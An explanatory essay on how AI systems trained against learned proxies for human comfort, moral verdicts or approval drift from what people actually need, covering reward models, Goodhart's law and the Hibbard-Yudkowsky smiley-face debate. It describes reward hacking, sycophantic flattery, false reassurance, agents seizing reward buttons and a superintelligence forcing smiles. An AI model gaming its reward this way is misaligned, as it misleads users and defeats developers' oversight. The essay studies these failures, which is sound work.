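# When an AI optimises a learned proxy for human emotional or moral response

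## What is a learned proxy for human reactions?

A learned proxy for human reactions is a machine-learning model whose score is used in place of a person's feeling, verdict or preference when developers cannot collect the real one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on such proxies because training by trial and error requires a judgement on every trial, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them all. The developers collect people's reactions to a sample of replies, train a second model to predict those reactions, and use its predictions as the reward.

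Suppose the developers of an emotional support chatbot want people in distress to be better off for having talked to it. They cannot measure that after every reply, so they ask some users how comforted they felt and train a model to predict the answer from the text of the conversation. They then adjust the chatbot until the model predicts high comfort ratings for its replies. If a man writes at midnight that he has quarrelled with his brother over money and cannot sleep, the model can score a reply before he reads it. Training doesn't require a live user, because the model can also score replies to old or invented messages.

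### From welfare to score

The score in this example sits at the end of a chain:

what matters (the man's welfare) → his reaction (he feels comforted) → the recorded signal (he gives a rating) → the trained model (it outputs a predicted rating)

Any one of these links can fail while the others hold. Suppose the man owes his brother the money and has not opened a letter from his bank for a month. A reply assuring him that nothing is urgent may comfort him. He gives it five stars, as the model predicted. The rating accurately reflects how he feels about the reply, but he is worse off for having received it.

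The recorded signal can misstate what the person felt. Some users click a thumbs-up out of politeness, and most click nothing. Nathan Lambert's textbook on the standard training method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists the usual instruments: a thumb up or down, a rating from one to five, or a choice between two replies. Each records only part of the reaction. Lambert notes that some early projects asked raters to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary choice for training. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes a project on training models for empathy, argues that the empathy a person wants shifts with recent events, health and passing mood, so what people consciously report can differ from what they need at that moment. If this is right, collecting more reports of the same kind will not help, because systematic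 errors do not average out.

The last link fails when the model generalises wrongly from an accurate record. If long replies happened to earn good ratings in the sample, the model may give a high score to a long, rambling reply that would irritate readers.

Three kinds of error follow, and each takes different evidence to detect. First, the model may mispredict the reaction, because the records are bad or because it learned badly from them. Developers can find this out by showing the replies to more people. Second, the reaction may be a poor guide to what matters. More ratings won't reveal this, because they measure only the reaction, so someone has to check how the man is sleeping or whether he opened the letters. Third, the system may change the people who react. After half a year of nightly reassurance, the man may have come to need it, so that the same words comfort him more than they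 used to. The predictor can be right every evening while this happens, so detecting the change requires comparing him with his earlier self or with similar people who never used the chatbot.

The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* provides useful terms for the second of these errors. It distinguishes true utility, which depends on everything we care about, from proxy utility, which is simpler. A proxy may leave out some of what matters, include everything but weigh it crudely, or measure something else that tends to accompany the good. Comfort is a proxy of both the first and third kinds, because feeling better at midnight is one part of the man's welfare and also a rough sign of how the rest of his life is going.

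### Predicted emotion, moral judgement and approval

Proxies differ in the reaction they predict. The support chatbot's proxy predicts emotion, and researchers at Tencent have built something close to it. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model in conversation with a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play a person with a given character, background, goal and hidden intention. After each reply, the second model estimates how the reply would make that person feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

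The Tencent group call this reward "verifiable" because, they argue, every change in the score follows from explicit reasoning about the character and the conversation. This makes the score traceable, but it doesn't show that a living person would feel the same. As evidence for that, they cite a correlation between the simulator's scores and established psychological questionnaires.

The designers of a simulated user also decide how easily it calms down. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots handle upset users, the simulator outputs changes in anger and trust after each turn, normally between −8 and +8. Its instructions forbid large improvements for "a single nice line". The rule is sensible, but it is the designers' guess about how people calm down, and a chatbot trained on the score would adapt to that guess.

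A learned proxy can also predict moral judgements. Developers could collect several thousand accounts of personal disputes, ask readers whether the narrator was in the wrong, and train a model to predict the majority's answer. They could then reward a chatbot for giving the predicted verdict. The people who react here are usually bystanders, whereas the emotion in the earlier example belongs to the person in the conversation. The verdict is also meant to indicate something different, namely whether the act was wrong. A reader's quick vote may get this wrong, even if morality consists in what people would judge on careful reflection.

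Predicted overall approval is the broadest of the three and the most common. The rater says which of two replies is better overall, and nobody records why. Accuracy, warmth, length and layout all affect that one choice.

Predictors of emotion, moral judgement and approval can score replies to the same message differently. If the man asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother, a predictor of emotion may score "anyone would have snapped" highest. A predictor of moral judgement may give its highest score to a reply telling him to apologise, if that is what most readers would conclude he should do. A predictor of approval will give high scores to replies with the mix of kindness, tidiness and agreement that its raters tended to pick.

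### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a learned proxy whose score serves as the reward when developers train another model. To build one, developers usually start with pairs of replies and have a rater pick one from each pair. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells him to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other says that the situation sounds stressful, suggests one quick run-through and a couple of main points, and tells him he can rest.

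The reward model assigns each reply a number, its score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the warm reply scores 2 and the blunt one scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent.

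Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each choice, the computer calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the warm reply and 1.31 if the rater picks the blunt one. The computer then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty and moves to the next pair. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the warm reply, the difference between the two scores settles near 1.

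This procedure uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 2 does not mean "comforted" or "good" in absolute terms. As Lambert points out, the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternative shown and need not be a good reply, since comparing two harmful replies still produces a winner. The formula also gives the same probability whether 73 per cent of people firmly prefer warmth or everyone is torn and chooses it 73 times in 100.

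Simulated users such as the one in *RLVER* skip this stage because a language model outputs the emotion score directly. They are still learned proxies, since the score depends on what the model learned in its own training.

### How a policy is optimised against the score

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible reply. Before training starts, the policy is the base model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over many thousands of rounds. Best-of-N draws N replies from the base model, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, compares the two methods on a common scale, the KL divergence.

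KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the base model's. It is the average, weighted by how often the new policy gives each reply, of the natural logarithm of the reply's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the base model writes the warm reply half the time and the blunt reply half the time. A policy that still does so has a divergence of 0, and one that gives the warm reply 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.37. Best-of-4 on the same base model returns the warm reply unless all four draws are blunt, so it does so 15 times in 16, for a divergence of 0.46. The divergence is much larger when training promotes a reply the base model almost never wrote. Raising a reply's probability from one in a thousand to nine in ten gives a divergence of about 5.9.

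Developers use the measure to limit how far optimisation can move the policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the task as finding the policy with the highest expected proxy score among those whose divergence stays within a limit *K*, and treats *K* as the amount of optimisation pressure. A common variant sets no fixed limit and instead subtracts from the score a penalty proportional to the divergence.

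The true reward appears in neither version, because nobody observes it. For Aouad and colleagues, the true reward is a hidden "gold" reward that encodes human preferences, and in their experiments a much larger reward model stands in for the humans. A gap between the proxy and the gold reward in this set-up means that the proxy mispredicted the gold reward. It cannot show whether the preferences were a good guide to anyone's welfare.

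Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the true objective more broadly, as whatever the developers actually want, and the "proxy gap" as that objective minus the proxy reward. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the size of this gap for a single reply means little. Their account of how replies are ranked still applies here. A proxy goes wrong when it ranks replies differently from the true objective, and optimisation does damage when it moves the policy towards replies that score higher but are worse.

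### Goodhart's law

The worry that a measure may fail under this sort of pressure comes from economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post apparently in Charles Goodhart's own words, reports that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen to target.

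Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated the observation as a law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law. The blog post calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

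Goodhart's own version fits the support chatbot more exactly. The regularity here is that high predicted comfort goes with real comfort among the replies the base model ordinarily writes. Training puts pressure on this regularity by favouring the highest-scoring replies, including kinds that were rare or absent when the raters did their work. The law describes a tendency without specifying its rate. In Neth's example, a university department targets its publication count, and its research improves at first but declines once members flood journals with variations on the same paper. He also shows that a proxy and the true good can sometimes reach their maximum together. Writers since Goodhart have distinguished several mechanisms that go under his name, and not all of them call for the same remedy.

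### What is special about reactions as a target

Much of this applies to any proxy, including test scores and step counts. Human reactions have further properties that make them awkward to optimise.

If half the users want advice when they are upset and half want only to be heard, an ordinary reward model that knows nothing about the individual will score the two kinds of reply about the same, even though every user prefers one to the other.

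Reactions can also be mistaken. A person may feel relieved because he believes something false, or condemn a friend after hearing only half the story. Raters often favour replies that agree with them, and training a chatbot on their choices can make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users when an accurate reply would not.

A reply can also influence the reaction used to judge it. A chatbot's charm can change a user's confidence in its answer to a sum without changing whether the answer is right. A system with a high score for predicted comfort may have helped the man with his brother and his debts, or it may have produced words that make him stop worrying about them. Smiles, which one early proposal would have made the basis of a machine's values, are ambiguous in the same way.

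## Would a machine rewarded for human smiles care about people?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted machines more intelligent than people to have an innate love of humans. *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) proposed that developers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the recogniser into a more complex machine as its source of reward. That machine would become more likely to repeat what it did before people seemed happy, and less likely to repeat what it did before they seemed unhappy. The recogniser is a learned proxy, and the complex machine is the policy.

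Hibbard meant this as an alternative to governing machines by laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he compares such laws to the fixed rules of an expert system, an older kind of AI program, and predicts that they would fail. He expected a machine that learned from happy and unhappy people to handle situations that no rule-writer had foreseen.

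Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If so, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because they would be much easier to mass-produce than happy people.

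Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) calls this scenario contradictory, because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. In an email to Yudkowsky, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do. He also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a design that Hibbard had already replaced.

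### The 2004 version

Hibbard's 2004 replacement has two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first recognises. Hibbard had the first set keep learning because he expected intelligent machines to change the world, which would leave a fixed recogniser out of date.

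Developers now divide the work in a similar way. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues propose learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it, partly because users understand their own aims only implicitly.

In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky dismissed the difference between Hibbard's two versions as irrelevant. The new version has to recognise agreement, so it still depends on what the machine counts as a person agreeing. He imagined tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" The design is also circular in a way that neither man discussed, because the recogniser is trained on the agreement of those it already counts as people. If it wrongly counted a talking doll as human, the doll's agreement would help to train it.

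On 15 June 2006, Hibbard answered by appealing to consensus. He argued that people agree on what words refer to well enough to understand one another, and that almost everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent machine, reinforced for classifying things as people do, would therefore learn to classify it the same way. Hibbard accepted that people disagree about some cases and claimed only that the machine would classify as they do where they agree.

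This is a good answer to the smiley-face example if the machine has learned to match people's judgements in general, not just on the cases it has seen. It doesn't help where people share a mistake. Suppose raters label photographs as happy or unhappy, and a skilled actor fools most of them. The recogniser that best matches their labels will mislabel the actor too, because it has learned which people look happy to other people.

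### Many categories fit the same smiles

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) gives his full reply, which is based on the difference between discriminating two things and classifying them. To discriminate between a smiling person and a molecular smiley face, a machine only has to detect that they differ, which any computer can do by comparing two image files. To classify them, it has to determine whether both belong under "smile", and neither image contains the answer. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, but a machine built to make people happy should not count her, because she is only paint.

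Developers convey the category they want through labelled examples. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the training data contains three smiles labelled positive, and several frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. The machine later encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. The original labels fit both a rule that accepts only human smiles and one that also accepts molecular smiley faces.

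An enormous number of rules can fit the same labels. Take images of two pixels, each black or white. There are four possible images and 2^4, or 16, ways of sorting them into positive and negative. Labelling three of the images leaves two of those ways, which differ only in where they put the fourth. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them. However many labels the developers supply, half of the remaining sortings will put any given unlabelled image in the positive class and half in the negative. How the learner classifies that image therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

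Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. But it failed in the Pentagon's tests. The tank pictures came from cloudy days and the forest pictures from sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The 100 test photographs shared this coincidence, so they could not reveal the problem.

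The story may be a legend. In a footnote to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a reprint of his chapter, Yudkowsky says he could find no first-hand report of it. The philosopher Colin Allen, whose comment appears with the reprint, remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier and thought it hardly enlightening. The story shows how a failure could happen, but it isn't evidence of how often such failures occur.

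The counting argument has a similar limit. It proves that labels alone cannot determine the category, but it doesn't show that a learner will choose a bad one. One early commenter on *Magical Categories* objected that the argument would imply that learning from examples never works, when it often does. Yudkowsky also mocked as naive the idea of making a chess player by feeding a neural network winning and losing sequences of moves. That idea now looks less naive, because the strong chess program Stockfish judges positions with a neural network, although it still searches through possible moves.

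### Legg's exchange with Yudkowsky

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and was one of Leike's co-authors, partly sided with Hibbard in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal. But he argued that intelligence depends on forming deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not fill the world with smiley faces by accident, though it might if that were its goal.

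Yudkowsky replied that a machine can notice that a case is unusual without knowing how to classify it. A superintelligence would know that a person smiling with half their face burned off is rare, but could not work out from the rarity alone whether to count this as a smile. He argued that deep abstractions don't help by themselves, because several may apply to the same object. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good. He added that Hibbard's plan would be worse off if the machine did distinguish smiles from happiness, because it would keep pursuing smiles.

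Legg thought the tank network failed because it learned from scratch on a small, biased set of pictures. He expected a superintelligence to draw on vast amounts of information from many sources and form good models of happiness, kindness and wisdom. He suspected developers could then open up its "brain", find those concepts and connect them to its goals without great difficulty.

Yudkowsky next argues that a machine predicting when people will say yes has to account for everything that makes them say it. People respond well to cocaine, and to bad arguments whose flaws they have missed. The category that best predicts approval therefore contains drugs and deception as well as real benefits. He compares this to predicting the behaviour of Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. While the safe stays shut, the predictor needs to know what Bob believes, but not whether the diamond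 is there.

Legg answered that moral talk is all around us, in soap operas, politics and a phone call from a friend who has just broken up with his girlfriend. He said a machine couldn't predict people well without understanding their values, but that understanding those values would not make the machine adopt them.

Legg was right about how much a machine could learn from ordinary human material. People also often write about the difference between what seems right and what is right, so a model that predicts their writing has to represent that difference to some extent. But representing that discussion is easier than working out what is right. Mindermann and Armstrong found a related difficulty in learning preferences from behaviour, described in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A man who eats cake every night may want the cake, or may want to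 stop but lack the self-control. His behaviour fits both explanations, and a general preference for simpler explanations is not enough to identify the right one.

### Telling smiles from pictures

The dispute mixes up two claims. One is that the machine cannot tell smiling people from pictures of smiles. The other is that it can, but is still rewarded for the wrong thing.

Current language models count against the claim that a capable machine could not tell a smiley face from a human smile. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, reported in a later comment on *Magical Categories* that he had asked a language model the smiley-face question and that it had answered correctly. He took this as evidence that "simple little words" such as "good" can convey what Yudkowsky thought they could not. One question to one model is a weak test, but the result is unsurprising because such models learn from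 an enormous range of text in which people discuss happiness, pictures and each other.

Another commenter in the thread noticed that Yudkowsky's scenario would be undermined if the machine could not distinguish tiny faces from real ones in any respect, because it then could not choose the tiny ones on the grounds that they take fewer resources to make. The scenario therefore needs a planner that represents the difference and a reward function that scores both kinds of face the same.

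Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not account for this combination. His 2001 design made it likely, because the recogniser was built from "relatively simple machines" and then fixed in place inside a more complex one. The complex machine would keep learning, but the recogniser that rewarded it would stay as crude as before. His 2004 design allows the recogniser to improve, and developers today can build reward models from large language models, so the recogniser need not be simple. Even so, a reward model may fail on inputs that the model it trains would describe correctly if asked.

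Turner's question did not test for that, because it asked a model for an opinion in words, whereas Hibbard's machine would search for whatever maximised its recogniser's output. One reply to Turner was that developers had trained the language model to produce answers that people rate highly, and that "no, that would be bad" is such an answer. Somebody else countered that success at this is evidence against Yudkowsky, because "answers that people rate highly" is also a complicated human category, and the model had learned it well enough to answer a strange question sensibly. Both points are fair. The model's answer shows that training on examples can convey a lot about human concepts, but it leaves open what happens when a policy searches hard for the recogniser's highest scores. Such a search favours extreme cases, where the usual link between score and value is most likely to fail, a problem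 that later writers call extremal Goodhart.

### A perfect recogniser of the wrong thing

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard's plan would fail even if the recogniser made no mistakes about smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the plan would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. A commenter suggested a less grotesque example, in which the machine puts a drug in the water supply that leaves everyone deeply content. Many of us would reject that result even if a recogniser of happiness were right about every person.

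In these examples the recogniser has predicted the reaction correctly, but a smile is a poor guide to what matters, and the machine has changed the people who smile.

Hibbard had considered some of these problems by 2006. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he asked for a fairer test in which the machine modelled what produced long-term happiness in each individual. It would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing by creating more of them, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also assign the dead the lowest possible value, which would remove any incentive to kill the unhappy. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, which was too quick, since each safeguard blocks a particular bad outcome. But someone has to foresee each outcome first, and Hibbard had turned to learning partly because he distrusted rules written in advance.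 The drug in the water might still satisfy every item if its effects lasted.

Current systems are a milder example of a machine that can tell the difference and still does the wrong thing. A chatbot can explain why flattery makes for bad advice and still flatter its users if its training rewarded flattering replies. People do something similar. A commenter on *Magical Categories* observed that we enjoy photographs of smiling babies and drink sugar-free cola. We enjoy them even though we know that the picture is not a baby and the drink is not fruit juice.

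### Does the reward become the goal?

Yudkowsky's objection usually rests on the assumption that a machine rewarded for smiles will end up pursuing smiles, or something its recogniser misclassifies as smiles. Turner challenged this in 2022 with a simpler set-up. A person watches an AI agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. The agent trains on increasingly difficult tasks until it is generally intelligent. Turner asked exactly what goes wrong. The standard answers are that the agent seizes the button or paralyses the person's face into a smile, but he thought neither had adequate support.

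His reason is that reward determines how training adjusts the network, and the network need not represent reward at all. Suppose the agent tells a joke, and the person smiles and presses the button. Training strengthens whatever inside the network led to the joke. That might be a habit of joking when someone is nearby, a desire to amuse this person, or a plan to get the button pressed. Each would have produced the same joke and earned the same reward.

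Turner expected the agent to develop many such tendencies, each active in particular situations, and probably no single overriding desire for smiles or reward. He still guessed that something would go wrong and that the result might be "bad but not horrible". He also thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it is very hard to train an agent whose settled goals concern only familiar quantities, such as the number of happy people.

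Several people replied that training favours compact solutions. They expected it to produce one general planner with a simple goal, because that takes up less of a network than a large collection of separate habits. Turner and others doubted this. They argued that planning from scratch in every situation wastes computation, and that a network could compactly store a procedure that generates different goals in different circumstances. Humans, the one example we have of general intelligence, also don't calculate everything they do from a single objective.

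Another reply concerned language models, whose training data already includes text about reward buttons. An agent built from one might recognise its situation, press the button because AIs do so in such stories, and receive a reward. Training would then strengthen button-pressing. Turner answered that knowing about reward is different from wanting it. He knows that his own brain has a reward system, but stimulating it is not his main concern. That distinction is correct, but the agent would not have to want reward at the start, because one successful attempt followed by further training would be enough. One participant pointed out that some AI systems had learned to exploit their reward signals, which shows that the outcome is possible but not that it is usual.

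The order in which an agent learns strategies may also matter. Suppose it discovers early that telling jokes reliably earns a reward. A later strategy that earned ten times as much would soon replace the joking, but one that earned only a tenth more might never do so, because the agent would rarely try it and would keep being rewarded for jokes. An agent with this history could keep telling jokes even after it became able to take the button.

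### What remains of each position

Turner's challenge weakens Yudkowsky's picture of the smile-maximiser, but it relies on a version of Yudkowsky's own argument. Many motives fit the same history of rewards, just as many categories fit the same labelled smiles. One participant who had often repeated the smiley-face scenario said he had never meant it as a forecast and used it because nobody knew how to rule it out. Turner's challenge leaves that use of the scenario intact, but the scenario has little support as a prediction of what a machine rewarded for smiles would do.

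Hibbard and Legg were right that a capable machine could learn what people mean by happiness, and that broad experience would correct many crude mistakes. But Hibbard was wrong to treat this as an answer to what the reward would make the machine care about, and Legg was more careful. A machine rewarded for smiles might come to care about people, because helping them is one way to make them smile and training would strengthen whatever led it to help. But the reward would equally strengthen charm or deception that made them smile, and a better smile recogniser would not distinguish these from help.

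Turner's point also offers less protection than it may seem to, because a proxy can do harm without giving the model a new goal. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model that writes the replies unchanged, but if the proxy scores a charming but false reply highest, the user receives that reply, whatever the model's goal.

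## Why does optimisation pull the predicted reaction away from the real one?

A reply can earn a high proxy score because people would react well to it, or because the proxy overrates it. Optimisation favours both kinds of reply, so its effect depends on what proportion of the highest-scoring replies are overrated. That proportion can be very different from what developers saw when they tested the proxy on ordinary replies.

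### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper is mostly about regulators and their metrics, but each mechanism has a counterpart when an AI optimises predicted feelings or moral judgements.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. A predicted comfort score reflects how much the reply would really comfort people, plus some error. If a developer picks the highest-scoring reply out of a hundred, it probably owes part of its lead to a lucky error. When true comfort and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of the lead that is real, on average, equals the variance of true comfort divided by the total variance. With a variance of 4 for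 true comfort and 1 for the error, a reply that scores 5 points above average is on average only 4 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, because every inexact measure has it. It is also fairly mild, because under these assumptions a higher score still means a better reply on average. Selecting harder therefore still helps, but by less than the scores suggest.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes replies outside the range in which anyone has observed people's reactions. Suppose raters saw replies containing up to two expressions of sympathy and preferred those with more. A reward model that fits a straight line to their choices will score a reply with twelve above any they saw, though most people would read it as mockery. A straight line is too simple for the real relationship between sympathy and approval, which bends beyond the observed range. Manheim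 and Garrabrant also describe a version in which the model is right about the whole observed range, but the relationship itself changes beyond it. For example, extra warmth might comfort a reader until he suspects that someone is trying to manage his feelings, and then put him off.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a system acts on something that correlates with its goal but doesn't cause it. Readers of personal disputes may tend to clear narrators who say they have apologised, because considerate people apologise more often and also behave better. If a chatbot helps users write up their quarrels, and its reward is the predicted chance that readers will clear them, it can add an apology to every account. The predicted verdict improves, and readers might well give that verdict, but the user behaved no better in the quarrel. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils'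 marks without teaching them anything.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. Suppose an airline's chatbot offers larger refunds to passengers whom a model rates as angrier. Once passengers find out, calm ones start writing in capitals, and a high anger rating no longer indicates a serious complaint. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case a cobra effect, after the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. A policy in training could exploit its reward model in the same way if it worked out how the model scores replies.

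Each mechanism can break any link in the chain from welfare to score. A reply may score highest because the model overestimates how much it comforts people, or because it comforts them a lot but helps them little. Selection for error operates in both cases, but the remedies differ. Having raters score some replies with twelve expressions of sympathy would correct the model's straight-line extrapolation, but collecting more verdicts on accounts with apologies would not help, because readers really do respond to apologies.

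### How optimisation reweights the replies

Idealised training has an exact solution. If the policy maximises its average proxy score minus a charge for KL divergence from the base model, the best policy is:

new probability = base probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here *r* is the reply's proxy score and β is the optimisation pressure, which equals one divided by the penalty per unit of divergence. *Z* is the sum of base probability × e^(βr) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy.

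The exponential arises because KL divergence measures change by the logarithm of the new probability over the old. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no improvement, so for every reply this logarithm must equal βr minus the same constant. The odds between two replies therefore change by a factor of e^(β × the difference in their scores). Any trait that goes with high scores, including agreement with the user, becomes more common in this way.

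In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) applies the formula to a case with three possible replies. He doesn't name the replies, but they could be a candid, a bland and a flattering answer to the man who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother. Acceptability is the probability that the reply is good.

| Reply | Base probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
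|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Bland | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flattering | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Gans sets the proxy score at 0.6 times the true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that happened to please the raters. The flattering reply scores the maximum of 1.0 on this feature, while the candid reply scores 0.2 and the bland one 0.3.

A developer who tested this proxy on the base model's replies would be satisfied with it. Its correlation with true acceptability on those replies is 0.88, and in pairs of different replies drawn from the base model, it scores the better one higher 92 per cent of the time. All its mistakes involve the flattering reply, which the base model writes only once in fifty attempts.

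At β = 40 the calculation goes as follows. Only differences between scores matter, so we can measure each score from the candid reply's 0.62:

- candid: 0.49 × e^0 = 0.4900
- bland: 0.49 × e^(40 × −0.14) = 0.49 × 0.0037 = 0.0018
- flattering: 0.02 × e^(40 × 0.02) = 0.02 × 2.2255 = 0.0445

These weights add up to 0.5363. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.914, 0.003 and 0.083. The mean acceptability is then 0.914 × 0.9 + 0.003 × 0.6 + 0.083 × 0.4, or about 0.86. The same steps for other values of β give this table:

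| β | Candid | Bland | Flattering | Mean proxy score | Mean acceptability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 40 | 91.4% | 0.3% | 8.3% | 0.621 | 0.857 | 0.67 |
| 160 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.630 | 0.650 | 1.62 |
| 400 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.640 | 0.404 | 3.84 |

The values of β look large only because the scores are so close together. Optimisation first removes the bland reply, which scores 0.14 below the candid one, and this benefits users. The flattering reply scores only 0.02 above the candid one and starts out about 25 times rarer, so it doesn't become as common as the candid one until β = 160. Mean acceptability peaks near β = 29, and past about β = 121 users would have been better off with the base model. From β = 40 to β = 400, mean acceptability falls by more than half, but someone watching only the proxy would see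 its mean score rise slowly and steadily, by 0.02 in total.

Gans chose these numbers to show that such a reversal can happen, so they are not evidence of how often it does. If the flattering reply had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, more pressure would have brought mean acceptability closer to 0.9. The outcome depends on a difference of 0.03 in the score of one rare reply, which few raters would have seen.

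### Rare errors and heavy tails

A real chatbot can write far more than three replies, and the proxy will badly overrate some of them. Whether these outnumber the replies that deserve the very highest scores depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare quickly in a light-tailed distribution such as human height, where nobody is twice as tall as the average, and slowly in a heavy-tailed one such as wealth, where a few people own thousands of times the average.

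Suppose true comfort follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every reply except one in 10,000, picked at random, which it overrates by 10 points. Among replies that score above 3, 93 per cent deserve to, and their average true value is 3.1. Above 4 only 24 per cent deserve to, and the average is 1.0. Above 5 nearly all the replies are mistakes, and the average is about 0, which is no better than choosing blindly. If the overrated replies were all poor ones, 2 points below average, the replies scoring above 5 would average about −2. (Because every error here has the same size, true value would recover among scores above 10. A properly heavy tail always has larger errors further out.)

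El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how the goal and the proxy's error are distributed. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, mostly assume that the goal and error are independent, and study the correlation between proxy and goal among an ever smaller fraction of top scorers. If the goal and error both follow bell curves, this correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the error's tail is exponential, the goal improves for a while and then stays level however high the score goes. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm, which they call a strong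 Goodhart's law.

They estimate that when errors have heavy tails, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may not support anything more selective than keeping the top 49 per cent of candidates. Keeping the top 1 per cent, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit also depends heavily on the shape of the error. At a correlation of 0.99, it is the top 14 per cent for heavy-tailed errors, but about one candidate in 50 billion under their formula for bell-curve errors.

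For human reactions, it is doubtful that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. A comfort predictor's largest errors may well fall on particular kinds of reply, such as confident reassurance that happens to be false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Optimisation then keeps improving the goal without limit, whether or not goal and error are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, even though the proxy becomes less and less informative about differences among the top scorers.

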